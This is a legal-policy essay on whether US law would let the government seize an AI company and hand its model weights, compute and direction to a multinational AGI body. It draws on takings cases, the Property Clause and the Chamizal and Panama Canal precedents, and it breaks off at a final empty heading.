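# Whether a government may transfer a seized AI project to an international body: the domestic law

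## What would handing a national AI project to an international body involve?

In an international AI project, several states would build advanced artificial intelligence together through an organization they jointly own and govern. A few private companies now do this work, and most of the leading ones are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An international project would have to hire such a company or acquire its assets. One conceivable route is for the US government to take over a company and then transfer its models, its computers or control of the company to an international body. States create such a body by agreement, and it can own property and make decisions in its own name. Few writers have asked whether US law allows the transfer.

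The US government could probably hand a seized AI project to an international body if Congress agreed. The President cannot give away federal property on his own authority. He would need a statute, or perhaps a treaty approved by two thirds of the senators present. The need for such authorization is settled law. Most of the rest is inference from older cases about other things, because no court has ruled on a gift of this kind. Handing over files and machines looks easier than handing over the power to decide what the machines train and when a model is released. It would be harder still to get a model back once another state has a copy.

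### What might change hands

An AI company's most valuable asset is its model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored in a file, and whoever has a copy can run the model. A government that gives away a copy keeps the original and loses only exclusivity, whereas if it gave away a ship or a plot of land, it would no longer have it. The same is true of source code, the programs that train and run the model. It is only partly true of know-how, since much of that is in employees' heads. Employees are not property, so the government could not transfer them. It could offer them jobs, or lend them to another organization if they agreed, but they could quit.

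Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run models, or time on them. A company may own chips, in which case there is something physical to hand over. It may also rent capacity from a cloud provider, which gives it only a contract, and the provider will often have a say in who takes that contract over.

The last item is direction, the power to decide what the project trains, tests and releases. Direction can change hands without any transfer of assets. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats "nationalization" as an imprecise word for several separate questions: who has custody, who may approve a release, who gets access, and who has the final decision. It places formal seizure at the far end of a long range of government control. In its best example, the US government brought about a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5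 model in 2026, while Anthropic remained a private company.

The government could also hand things over in several ways. It could give the international body title, which is legal ownership, and would then have no rights left unless the terms of the gift reserved some. It could lend a cluster for some years, or license the weights, with conditions if it wished, so that the body may run a model that the United States still owns. It could share custody, for instance by encrypting a file and splitting it among several states so that none of them can open it alone. Or it could keep everything and give other states votes on a board that decides how to use it.

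### Where the idea comes from

In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity in the world. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come first and refused to give up its veto over penalties, and the plan failed.

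The AI proposals are less sweeping. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a partnership of the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western companies. He thinks it is misleading to call such schemes a "CERN for AI", as people often do, because the most advanced AI has far more military use than the particle physics done at CERN, the European laboratory. He prefers the model of the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme in which allies helped pay for the F-35 and got access in tiers that reflected their contributions. He ranks his partnership above both a private project and a purely national one for legitimacy and safety, but below both for feasibility.

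A purely national project has had official support. In 2024, a commission reporting to the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a US national project unacceptably dangerous, but they list how it could bring in other AI projects, including foreign ones, as a question that should be answered. A transfer to an international body would be one answer, though they do not develop it.

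Some plans leave out the United States. Uppsala University (2026) summarizes a memo urging mid-sized economies to pool compute, energy, talent and data and build competitive models themselves. CFG, a European think tank, describes a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative that France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch in early 2026.

### Forethought's draft treaty

The most concrete plan for an international project that includes the United States is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, modelled the plan on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global communications satellite network. The plan comes with a treaty draft in plain English. Its author expects to be wrong about the specifics, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes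 the work as unfinished and says Forethought has no current plans to take it further. The plan is still useful to a lawyer because it includes specific numbers.

Nine states would found the organization. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules without joining would receive 10%. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none.

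A simple majority would settle most questions, so on most questions the United States would decide by itself. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six states out of nine. Major decisions include:

- which company gets the development contract,
- the limits on what values and loyalties the developers may give a model,
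- when to deploy a model and when to release its weights,
- whether to pass intellectual property to a private company,
- who may join, and any amendment of the treaty.

The United States could therefore block anything, but for a major decision it would need at least five of its eight partners.

That last point depends on a detail on which the note is inconsistent. Forethought's summary of the plan requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty text requires only the two-thirds vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 remaining points, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision alone under the draft text. The founders' consent is therefore a more dependable check on American control than the two-thirds vote.

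Forethought adds physical checks. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches for them. If the technology allows it, the organization would encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the founders, who could decrypt them only if two thirds agreed. Forethought says these measures are meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once it has AGI. The treaty text also omits the kill switches and the split weights.

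Members would also have to allow domestic training runs above 10^27 computing operations (a threshold the organization could change) only with the organization's approval and under its oversight. The arrangement would be interim, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Forethought envisions the organization contracting development out to one or more firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and owning the resulting models. It never assumes that a government seizes a company. But members could pay their share in services or products as well as money, and a government that already held an AI company might well offer the company as payment.

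### Where matters stood in late 2026

No organization like this existed in early December 2026, and the governments asking for a new body wanted something more modest. On 22 September the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. This body would inspect other people's models but would not own any. Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed, but at least three of Forethought's nine founders, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, did not.

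The US government preferred to rely on promises from companies. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read this as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed much of the commitment and stressed that it was voluntary. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no federal law required AI developers to report safety incidents to the government.

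The administration made looser agreements abroad. In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported. Two months later, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) described the planned mechanism for reporting serious incidents as not yet operational. The accord in that headline is a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Four of Forethought's other founders (the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia) signed it, but it does not pool the signatories' models. In a Paris appeal of 9 November, covered by Libnanews, governments and seven companies backed independent assessments, but the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

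Public ownership had become an ordinary topic. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were open to the government owning part of the AI companies. Owning part of a company is far short of seizing it, and The Cairo Review judged the United States not close to formal nationalization. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and Sanders planned to reintroduce his AI bill in January. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the bill would suspend advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements and would permanently ban superintelligence. Sharing a national project with eight allies would require a different bill, which nobody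 seems to have drafted.

### The test case

The legal questions are easier to answer about one definite set of facts. So suppose that the US government has acquired the assets of a single American AI company, by whatever lawful or doubtful means. It then agrees with the other eight states on Forethought's list to create an international body, and promises to give that body five things:

1. the weights of the company's models;
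2. the source code;
3. a cluster of chips that the company owned, standing in the United States;
4. the computing capacity that the company leased from a cloud provider;
5. direction of the project from then on.

The body uses the stricter form of Forethought's voting rules, under which six of the nine founding states must approve a major decision. Staff may move with the project or leave. The states could also add kill switches and split the model weights.

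This test case is harsher than anything Forethought proposes because it combines a seizure with a gift. A court could also uphold some of the five promises and reject others. For example, it could accept the gift of the cluster but object to the transfer of authority to direct the project. The American majority of votes complicates the case, because the United States would be giving its property to a body whose everyday decisions it controls but whose major decisions it can only block.

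### The constitutional law a reader needs

The US Constitution divides federal power among three branches. Congress, which consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate, passes statutes and controls spending. The President carries out those statutes, commands the armed forces and conducts foreign relations. The federal courts decide disputes and may refuse to apply a statute, treaty or presidential order that conflicts with the Constitution.

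A statute needs a majority in both houses and the President's signature, or two thirds of both houses if he vetoes it. The United States can make agreements with other countries in three ways, and American lawyers call only the first a "treaty". The President makes an Article II treaty with the consent of two thirds of the senators present; the House has no vote. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute or joint resolution of both houses. A sole executive agreement rests on the President's own constitutional authority and needs no vote in Congress. The three would look much alike to the eight partner states, since each can bind the United States under international law, but they differ a great deal in what they can accomplish within the United States.

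All international agreements and statutes rank below the Constitution. The leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) states this most plainly. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a military court could not try an American sergeant's wife without a jury for a murder at an air base in England, although an agreement with Britain allowed such trials. Courts treat the principle as settled. In the test case, a promise to eight allies cannot free the government from constitutional limits at home. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and it would owe the company that money even if it had already promised the weights to somebody else by treaty.

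## What can the government take from an AI company, and may it take it for an international body?

A government can transfer only the rights it holds. If it has the use of a data centre for six months, it cannot hand the data centre over permanently. What the United States could transfer in the test case therefore depends on how it took over the company. There are at least four ways to do that, and what the government ends up holding differs greatly between them.

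| Form of control | What the government then holds | What it could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | A contract for goods or services | The goods, and the services if the contract allows |
| Temporary operation | Possession of the plant, while the company keeps title | Use of the plant for the same period |
| Shares | Some or all of the company's stock | The stock |
| Condemnation (compulsory purchase) | Title to the assets that Congress names | The assets, if Congress also authorizes the gift |

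Only condemnation gives the government title to the weights and the machines. Congress has to authorize condemnation, and no existing statute seems to fit an AI company.

### Orders and seizures

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is usually the first statute people mention. Title I lets the President require a company to put certain contracts ahead of its other work, and lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The government might use it to get chips or cloud computing ahead of other customers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, but no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

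Recent administrations have been more willing to threaten to use the Defense Production Act. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he would use it to get the company's technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought the legality depended on exactly what the Pentagon was demanding. In November, officials reportedly wondered whether the Act could help them restore Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* pointed out that the Act gives no explicit power to choose a company's chief executive, so the idea was to pressure the board by pushing Nvidia's production towards military work.

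An order under the Defense Production Act can hurt a company badly, but it leaves the government as a customer. If the government orders the right to run a model, it can share the model only as far as the contract allows. A court might still accept an order for computing time for an allied project, because the Act's definition of national defence includes military and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. The power also depends on Congress periodically renewing the Act. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so a lawyer would first check the current expiry date.

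Title II of the Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009 (Press 2026, *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*).

Title II was still in force in April 1952, when President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The companies' presidents continued to run the mills, but on the government's behalf. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and the government had not used Title II because it found the procedure too slow. The standard test now comes from Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. A President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain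 when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will.

A President who seized an AI company on his own authority today would probably do worse in court than Truman did, because Congress has since repealed the main statute Truman neglected to use. One old seizure power survives in Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses certain government orders. But the orders must be for things that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work, and supplies for a nine-state laboratory would not qualify.

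Even a lawful seizure of this type is temporary. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court considered a mine that the government had run for several months in 1943, again because of a strike. The company kept title and got the mine back. The Court still called it a taking and made the government pay $2,241.26 for losses that its control had caused.

A temporary seizure could do an AI company permanent harm. If officials ran the company for six months and gave copies of its weights to eight allies, returning the data centre would not make the weights secret again. A court could well treat the copying as a permanent taking of the weights, even if the order called the seizure temporary. No court has decided this question.

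### Shares

The Trump administration has mostly bought its stakes in companies. By November 2026 it held stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). It acquired 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, largely in exchange for grants that the government had already promised, and became Intel's largest single shareholder.

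The legal basis for many of these deals is weak. The Pentagon has relied partly on Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President "make provision" for purchases and for developing production capacity. Press argues that in 1951 the phrase meant making contracts. If it had also covered buying into companies, much of Title II would have been unnecessary. Title III also requires the President personally to certify an industrial shortfall and notify Congress in writing, and Press finds no sign that he did. The Pentagon's other source of money is its Industrial Base Fund, but the permitted uses that Congress listed in December 2025 do not include buying equity. Press concedes that the department might find a better basis in its broad contracting powers.

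According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Congress has expressly authorised only a handful of agencies to hold equity, including the International Development Finance Corporation. Senator Jack Reed told a hearing that the legal basis for the Pentagon's deals "appears questionable", Defense One (2026) reported. *'This pushes the boundaries'* (Mueller, 2026) describes a legal opinion, seen by Semafor, that defends the deals. The administration had not published one. Both houses of Congress have worked on limits. *House Defense Production Act Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* (Gillman, 2026) covers the House's attempt, and the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would stop the Pentagon from using the Industrial Base Fund for equity.

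The deals have survived so far partly because the companies agreed to them. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts this consent with Truman's seizure, because a company that has just sold shares to the government is unlikely to sue over the sale, even if it sold under pressure.

The government may next take stakes in AI companies. Sanders's plan for public ownership would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in stock (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). OpenAI has reportedly discussed a 5% government stake (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which ownership schemes share out AI's profits and which improve public oversight.

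None of these schemes would give the government the weights, because a company's property belongs to the company and not to its shareholders. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), where it held that Israel did not own companies in which it had only an indirect interest through other companies. Special control rights don't change this. In September 2026 the Pentagon invested in Elmet, a tungsten producer, and got the right to appoint a director, veto changes of control and reserve the output of the projects it funded. The Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* calls the arrangement close to "quasi-nationalization". The Pentagon could use those rights to block a sale of Elmet, but not to transfer Elmet's equipment to another country.

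A government with a majority of the votes could elect directors who would make the transfer. But directors may not give away a company's main asset while other shareholders object, so the government would have to buy out the other shareholders or get the international body to pay a fair price. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 is another obstacle, because it allows an agency to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. An ordinary business owned by the government arguably isn't acting as an agency, but that is harder to argue if the government bought the business to carry out an agreement with eight foreign states.

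### Condemnation

The remaining option is compulsory purchase. Under a condemnation statute, the government names the property, pays for it and gets title, even if the owner objects. The general federal condemnation statutes deal with land. The federal rules of court procedure also cover movable property, but they only govern how the case is run and don't supply the power to take anything. Congress would need to pass a new act that identified the company's assets or set out a way to identify them.

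Congress did something comparable in the 1970s, when it required bankrupt railways in the Northeast to transfer their lines to a new corporation, Conrail, in return for Conrail securities. The railways' creditors complained that the securities might be worth too little. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court let the plan proceed because the creditors could sue the United States for any shortfall. The method is a good parallel for transferring an AI project, though the facts are less similar because the railways were insolvent and Conrail was American.

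### What the government would get

The weights and the code are probably trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data in judging rivals' applications and to disclose some of it. The Court said this would be a taking of data submitted between 1972 and 1978 if it broke the guarantee of confidentiality that Monsanto had under the law in those years. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted later, because applicants could by then see from the law how the agency might use or disclose their data.

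No court has applied *Monsanto* to model weights, but its reasoning fits a closely guarded model well, though not one that anyone can download, since there is no secret left to take. The case also suggests that the terms of disclosure matter. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily show the government their strongest models before release. A developer would have a strong claim if officials promised confidentiality and then passed the weights to allies, but a weaker one if it had submitted the weights under a law permitting such sharing.

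Taking title to a secret could also mean either of two things. The government could take a copy and leave the company with its own, or take the whole secret and make the company delete every copy. The test case doesn't specify which of these a transfer of "the weights" means, and the statute would have to. If the international body is meant to be the only holder, the deletion order matters as much as the transfer. And the body would have to keep the weights confidential, because a secret stops being property if its holder discloses it freely.

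Copyright adds a small complication. American law protects source code as a literary work, but weights may have no copyright, since a training process produces the numbers and the law requires a human author. Section 201(e) of the Copyright Act (title 17 of the US Code) gives no effect to a government's seizure of a copyright from an "individual author" who has never voluntarily transferred it. The section would rarely apply to an AI company's code, because the law treats the company as the author of code that employees write as part of their job, and outside contractors normally sign their rights over. However, nobody seems to have litigated this.

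Under section 1498 of title 28, when someone uses a patented invention "by or for the United States" without permission, the patent owner can only sue the government for compensation and cannot stop the use. This gives the government something like a compulsory licence, but not title to the patent. An international body training models for nine states is not obviously working "for the United States", even with the United States holding 52% of it. Congress would be wise to condemn the patents or extend the section. Neither would help with the foreign data centres, which are subject to the company's foreign patents and beyond the reach of American condemnation law.

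The cluster that the company owns is the simplest item. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a scheme that required raisin growers to give part of their crop to the government without payment, 47% of it in one year. The Court held that the government must pay when it takes movable goods, just as when it takes land. Chips are movable goods, so the government would have to pay for them. If lenders have claims on the chips, part of the compensation goes to them, but the government can still get clear title.

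If the AI company leases its computing capacity, the government can take over the lease, but only for the months that remain. If the cloud provider objects to a new customer, the government might condemn the contract and add a priority order to keep the machines running. It could also condemn the provider's data centre, but then it would owe the provider for the building and might owe the AI company nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output, so a customer lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court denied the customer compensation because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it.

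Licences from third parties have the same weakness. The company may have licensed training data, software tools or patents, and it often can't assign these licences without the licensor's consent. When the government takes over the company's rights, it gets them with those limits attached, unless it also condemns the licensor's rights and pays for them, which could require dozens of seizures instead of one.

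The staff remain free to leave, since the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. The Institute for Law & AI notes that section 703 of the Defense Production Act lets agencies hire outside the civil service rules at higher pay. That would help fill federal jobs, but not jobs at an international body.

### Does "public use" include use by other countries?

Even if Congress passes the statute, the Fifth Amendment allows it to take property only for public use. The company would argue that a laboratory belonging to nine countries is not a public use.

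The Supreme Court has read "public use" broadly in modern cases. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the owner of a sound department store in Washington objected to losing it in a slum clearance scheme that might pass the land to private developers. He lost because the Court left it almost entirely to Congress to decide what served the public. *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984) went further. A few families owned much of Hawaii's land, and the state used condemnation to transfer the land under people's houses from the landlords to the tenants. The Court upheld the law unanimously because breaking up concentrated ownership was a rational public purpose, even though the public never used the land and the state hardly held it. The Court also accepted a public use in *Monsanto*, where the direct beneficiaries were the owner's business rivals.

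In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Court voted five to four to allow a Connecticut city to take homes for an economic development plan. Justice Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote, added that courts should strike down a taking whose stated purpose is a pretext for favouring a particular private party. The decision was very unpopular, and many states changed their own laws in response. In 2021 three justices wanted to hear another public use case, *Eychaner v. City of Chicago*, and two of them said the Court should reconsider *Kelo*. A company challenging a seizure would therefore have some hope of a stricter rule.

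None of those cases involved a foreign beneficiary. Under an older line of authority, one government may not condemn property for another. In *Kohl v. United States* (1875), the Supreme Court described eminent domain as a power to take property for a sovereign's "own public uses, and not for those of another". Four years earlier, in *Trombley v. Humphrey*, the Michigan Supreme Court had refused to let the state condemn land for a federal lighthouse. In 1913 Wyoming's highest court stopped a company from condemning land in Wyoming for a reservoir that would irrigate only Colorado.

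These decisions are less of an obstacle than they look. The remark in *Kohl* was not necessary to the result. The Court was explaining why the federal government could condemn land in Cincinnati without relying on Ohio's power. Other state courts allowed states to condemn land for federal buildings. Courts have also generally accepted a project that crosses a state line if the people of the condemning state get a real share of the benefit. The test case easily meets that standard, provided the United States actually benefits.

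### The Chamizal settlement

The United States has taken private property from its own residents to give it to another country. El Chamizal was a piece of land between El Paso, Texas, and Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. The Rio Grande, which marked the border, shifted south in the nineteenth century and left formerly Mexican land on the American side. A 1911 arbitration awarded part of the tract to Mexico, but the United States rejected the award and people went on living there.

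The two governments settled the matter in August 1963 with a treaty to dig a new channel for the river and run the border down the middle. According to the text in the National Park Service's *The Chamizal Convention*, the work would move 823.50 acres from the north side of the river to the south: 366.00 in the Chamizal tract, 264.34 further east and 193.16 in the southern part of Cordova Island. Mexico gained only 630.34 of those acres, because the Cordova land was already Mexican. The United States gained 193.16 acres in the northern part of Cordova Island.

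The land was to pass "in absolute ownership, free of any private titles". Neither government would pay the other for the land, but a Mexican bank would pay the United States for buildings left standing. The United States agreed that, once both countries had passed the necessary legislation, it would acquire the land "in conformity with its laws" and move the people out.

The U.S. Congress' *American-Mexican Chamizal Convention Act of 1964* (1964), passed in April, authorized the Secretary of State, through the American boundary commissioner, "to acquire by donation, purchase, or condemnation, all lands required" for several purposes, the first of which was "for transfer to Mexico". The Act authorized up to $44.9 million, of which $4.2 million could go on moving costs and other losses beyond the price of the property. It also left owners free to assert their constitutional rights. Congress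 used the same formula for a later boundary treaty with Mexico, and the provision was still in the U.S. Code (2012).

Nearly 5,600 people had to move. The National Park Service says owners received at least fair market value. Some former residents told interviewers in 1994 that they were satisfied, but Ana Parra, who had run a grocery with her husband, was not. She said officials had promised to pay for all the family's losses but only sent a truck. Others objected to the transfer itself. In the National Park Service's *People React*, El Paso resident Ray Denny says that when the government takes such land and "gives it to any other country, it's time to fight!"

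Chamizal is by far the best precedent for the test case. Congress expressly authorized condemnation for transfer to a foreign state, and the United States kept no share in the land it gave. Chamizal shows that Congress and the President thought they could do this, but none of the Supreme Court's leading public use decisions reviewed it.

A company's lawyer would say that Chamizal concerned a border dispute, which only a national government can settle. Mexico had a serious claim to the land, and an arbitral tribunal had partly upheld it. The land had to go to Mexico because the purpose was to make it Mexican territory. By contrast, nobody claims that Germany or Japan already has a right to an American company's model. The government could get most of the benefits of cooperation by keeping the model and sharing access, so the lawyer would argue that giving it away mainly serves the foreign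 recipients. The voting rules support this argument, since the United States could block major decisions but could not make the body do what Americans needed.

The government would answer that courts don't ask whether a taking was the best way to reach a goal. In *Midkiff* the Court looked only at the purpose of the taking, not at its mechanics. If Congress finds that a joint project would make Americans safer than a race among allies, or that the allies will contribute money and chip-making equipment in return, the taking serves a public purpose, and Americans benefit even if other people do too. Foreign relations are among a national government's most traditional purposes.

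The government has the stronger argument, at least under current law. A court would probably uphold the taking if Congress had made findings of that kind and the United States kept a real share in the body's work. The government's case would be weaker if the statute barely explained the taking, or if the United States handed everything over and got nothing back. No court has ruled on a taking like this, so both predictions are inferences from domestic cases.

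### What the Treasury would owe

Just compensation is usually the market value at the time of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts look at what the owner lost, so the company gets nothing extra if nine governments would find the model far more useful than any private buyer would. The government also cannot lower the price by announcing the seizure in advance and then pay that lower price.

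If the government takes the assets without a formal condemnation case, the company's remedy is to sue in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act, an 1887 statute that allows constitutional money claims against the United States. The company has six years to file, and a judge decides without a jury. If the government starts a condemnation case, a federal district court sets the compensation instead. In either case, the Constitution does not require payment in advance, so long as the owner has a reliable way to get paid later. Under *Monsanto*, an owner who can sue for compensation normally cannot get an order stopping a lawful taking for public use, so the weights could be abroad years before the company is paid.

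If no statute authorized the taking, the company can get its property back instead of compensation. The steel companies got their mills back because President Truman had lacked the power to seize them, so nobody needed to value the mills. An AI company would therefore challenge the government's authority first and argue about compensation only if it lost.

Valuing a leading AI company would be very hard. Few such companies exist, and nobody sells them whole. A recent share price reflects hopes about products that don't exist yet and the value of researchers who may leave after the seizure. A judge could estimate future profits or the cost of building an equivalent model from scratch, but the two estimates might differ by a factor of ten. In land cases, owners usually get nothing for lost business. But when the Army took over a laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in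 *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the government also had to pay for the value of the customer base, because it had effectively taken the business. An AI company would rely heavily on that case.

In an invented example, investors value the company at $300 billion before the taking. The government takes the weights, the code, the cluster and the cloud contract, and makes the company delete its copies. The company is left with cash, a brand and some patents, together worth $40 billion, so the Treasury owes $260 billion. If the case lasts five years and the court adds simple interest at 4% a year, the Treasury owes another $52 billion, for a total of $312 billion.

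The assets now belong to the international body. If they are all it owns and are still worth $260 billion, the American 52% share is worth about $135 billion. The other $125 billion or so has gone to the partners or into equity that the body plans to sell later. The partners might agree with the United States to make up for this with cash or equipment, but the company's claim against the United States would be for the full amount whether or not they did.

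The government would owe less if it took only a copy. Suppose the company keeps its own weights, machines and staff, and its value falls to $180 billion because it no longer has the secret to itself. By the same method, the Treasury owes $120 billion. The government would argue that it owes less than that, since some of the fall would come from having a new state-backed competitor, and the Fifth Amendment does not protect anyone from competition. Separating the loss caused by competition from the loss caused by taking the secret would require lengthy expert testimony.

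## Who may give federal property away?

Once the government owns the weights and the machines, the Property Clause of the Constitution (Article IV, section 3, clause 2) governs who may give them to the international body. Under it, Congress "shall have Power to dispose of" federal territory and other federal property, and to make the rules that govern them.

The clause covers more than land. In *Royal Indemnity Co. v. United States* (1941), a tax collector cancelled a bond and gave up the interest due under it. The Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so, because only Congress can release the government's rights or let an official release them.

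Congress can give federal property away by statute, but lawyers disagree about whether the President and two thirds of the Senate can also do it by treaty, without the House of Representatives. If so, the President and the Senate could transfer the weights to the international body over the House's objections. If only Congress has the power, the United States could keep the promise it made in the treaty only by passing a law.

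### The Panama Canal case

In September 1977 President Carter signed a treaty that gave Panama the Panama Railroad and some buildings at once, and the canal at the end of 1999. He asked only the Senate to approve it. Sixty members of the House sued, claiming that the Property Clause entitled them to a vote. The trial court dismissed the case because the members had not shown that the treaty injured them. In *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), the D.C. Circuit also ruled against them, by two judges to one, but on the ground that the Constitution did not entitle them to a vote.

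The majority began with the wording of the clause, which gives Congress a power without calling it exclusive. Article I gives Congress power over foreign commerce in the same words, and the United States often regulates foreign commerce by treaty. The judges thought the framers had used stricter language when they wanted to exclude treaties. For example, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", so a treaty cannot spend money by itself. A treaty probably cannot impose taxes either, since revenue bills must start in the House.

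The majority then turned to the drafting history. The Property Clause grew out of competing state and national claims to the western lands. The framers worried about giving land to foreigners when they debated the treaty power. Elbridge Gerry feared that a peace treaty might give up the edges of the country, and Roger Sherman proposed that no treaty should cede territorial rights without the legislature's approval. The committee that settled the text rejected a vote for the House and required two thirds of the Senate for every treaty. An amendment proposed at Virginia's ratifying convention would have required three quarters of both houses for treaties ceding territory, but it also failed. The majority concluded that the framers had considered giving the House a vote and decided against it.

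The Supreme Court had never decided whether a treaty alone could transfer federal property, but some of its remarks supported the majority. In *Holden v. Joy* (1872), a case about land granted to the Cherokee, it said that a treaty can convey good title to federal land without an Act of Congress. The Court did not need to say this to decide the case, because Congress had later recognized the grant. The majority also cited a 1955 treaty with Panama, which transferred some property directly and made other transfers depend on legislation. In the majority's view, negotiators could choose either method.

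Judge MacKinnon dissented. He accepted that the President could negotiate about property, but thought it could change hands only after both houses had voted. His best argument was that it would be unreasonable for the Constitution to protect $8 billion in the Treasury more closely than canal property that a Senate committee had valued at the same amount. The Property Clause, like the spending and tax clauses, stands apart from the long list of powers in Article I. Article IV also gives Congress the power to admit new states, and he doubted that anyone would claim a treaty could do that.

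MacKinnon also had remarks from the Supreme Court on his side. *United States v. Celestine* (1909) describes the power as belonging to Congress "and to it alone", although that case did not concern a treaty with a foreign country. His account of past dealings with Panama is more persuasive. By his count, Congress had approved every earlier transfer of American property to Panama. It authorized a small transfer of land in 1932, the transfer of waterworks and railway land in 1943, and, in 1957, the main transfers under the 1955 treaty. The parts of that treaty that took effect directly only adjusted boundaries, and he argued that Congress had approved even those by authorizing money to replace lost facilities.

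The majority's reading fits the words better, but it has an odd result. In the invented example used earlier, where the seized assets were worth $260 billion, the President and 67 senators could give all of them away but could not appropriate any money to pay the company for them.

The founders' intentions are also less clear than the majority suggested. *Disposal by Treaty of United States Property Rights in Panama* (1967), a report by Congress's research service, describes a dispute over the Jay Treaty with Britain, which required the United States to pay compensation. In 1796 the House debated for more than a month whether it had to provide the money. President Washington, who had presided over the Constitutional Convention, insisted that a treaty was valid without the House's approval. Thomas Jefferson thought the House could refuse whenever a treaty dealt with matters entrusted to Congress.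 The report quotes a scholar who studied the debate and found the founders almost evenly divided.

The same report describes a plan that resembles the test case more closely than the 1977 treaty does. Under a draft treaty of 1967, an international body, the Joint Administration of the Panama Canal, would have run the canal and taken over the assets and debts of the US government's canal company. The American President would have appointed five of its nine board members and Panama's president the other four. The researchers therefore had to ask whether a treaty alone could transfer federal property to a joint body with an American majority. The draft never came into force, so no court ruled on the question.

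### How much weight the decision carries

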